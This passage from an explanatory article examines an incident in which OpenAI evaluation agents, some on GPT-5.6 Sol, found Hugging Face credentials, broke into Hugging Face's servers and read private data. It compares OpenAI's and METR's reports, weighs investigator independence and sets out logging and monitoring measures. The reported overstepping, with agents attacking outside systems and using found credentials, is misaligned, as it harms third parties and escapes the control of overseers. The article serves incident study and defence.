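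The reports also differ on details. OpenAI says an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR says it found two. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify its claims, so nobody reconciled such differences.

A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have, and wanted legislation to require this after serious incidents if companies do not grant it voluntarily.

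METR's researchers had already addressed this concern in their report. They acknowledged that their work depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

The findings on how the agents behaved are fairly well supported, because the researchers could trace messages to individual transcripts. But the public must rely mostly on what OpenAI says about why the warnings failed, how training contributed and whether the remedies will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate the role of training and the proposed remedies, and that this could take weeks or months.

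### What the case cannot show about ordinary products

The incident does not show how often an agent in normal use would attack another company. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days, and had given many of them impossible tasks. Few businesses would use agents this way.

OpenAI later tested how much its normal safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and harness from OpenAI's Codex product, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the product. A business that builds its own agent on the same model writes its own instructions, so it may not get the same protection.

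Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also entered Hugging Face's servers and read private data, so the research model was not solely responsible. The same design weaknesses are common in ordinary products. The Drift theft also began with credentials stored where an attacker could reach them, and the PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file.

### What to preserve before an incident

The investigators' difficulties suggest that a platform should give each agent run its own identity on every shared service and log that identity with every request. If OpenAI's package service had done this, investigators could have matched messages to agents directly instead of relying on names the agents had invented.

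The platform should also continuously copy transcripts, including the exact time of each action, to storage that the agent cannot reach, so that a container reset cannot erase the record of the agent's latest work. At about four bytes a token, 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take up only 26 GB, which is cheap to store.

A separate log of outgoing traffic would show which outside services the agents had contacted. The platform should also keep a fingerprint of every credential an agent uses, including any it finds itself. OpenAI could then have checked for Hugging Face credentials as soon as it read the disclosure on 16 July, four days before it linked the incident to its own agents.

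Responders should copy a compromised system before they rebuild it. OpenAI says it preserved the old package service's storage on 5 July, but the rebuilt service started without the agents' earlier messages, and METR saw no message board data from before 6 July. Investigators also need access to the copy, or they may miss how the behaviour began.

A 30-day log would have been too short here as well. On 20 July, it would have included the June alert but not the first messages in May or the first use of the package service to reach the internet.

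Companies should also record their own decisions about alerts, including who allowed a run to continue and what that person knew. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. One of his readers replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. Agent transcripts cannot settle whether OpenAI acted intentionally or recklessly, because that depends on what its staff knew when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July.
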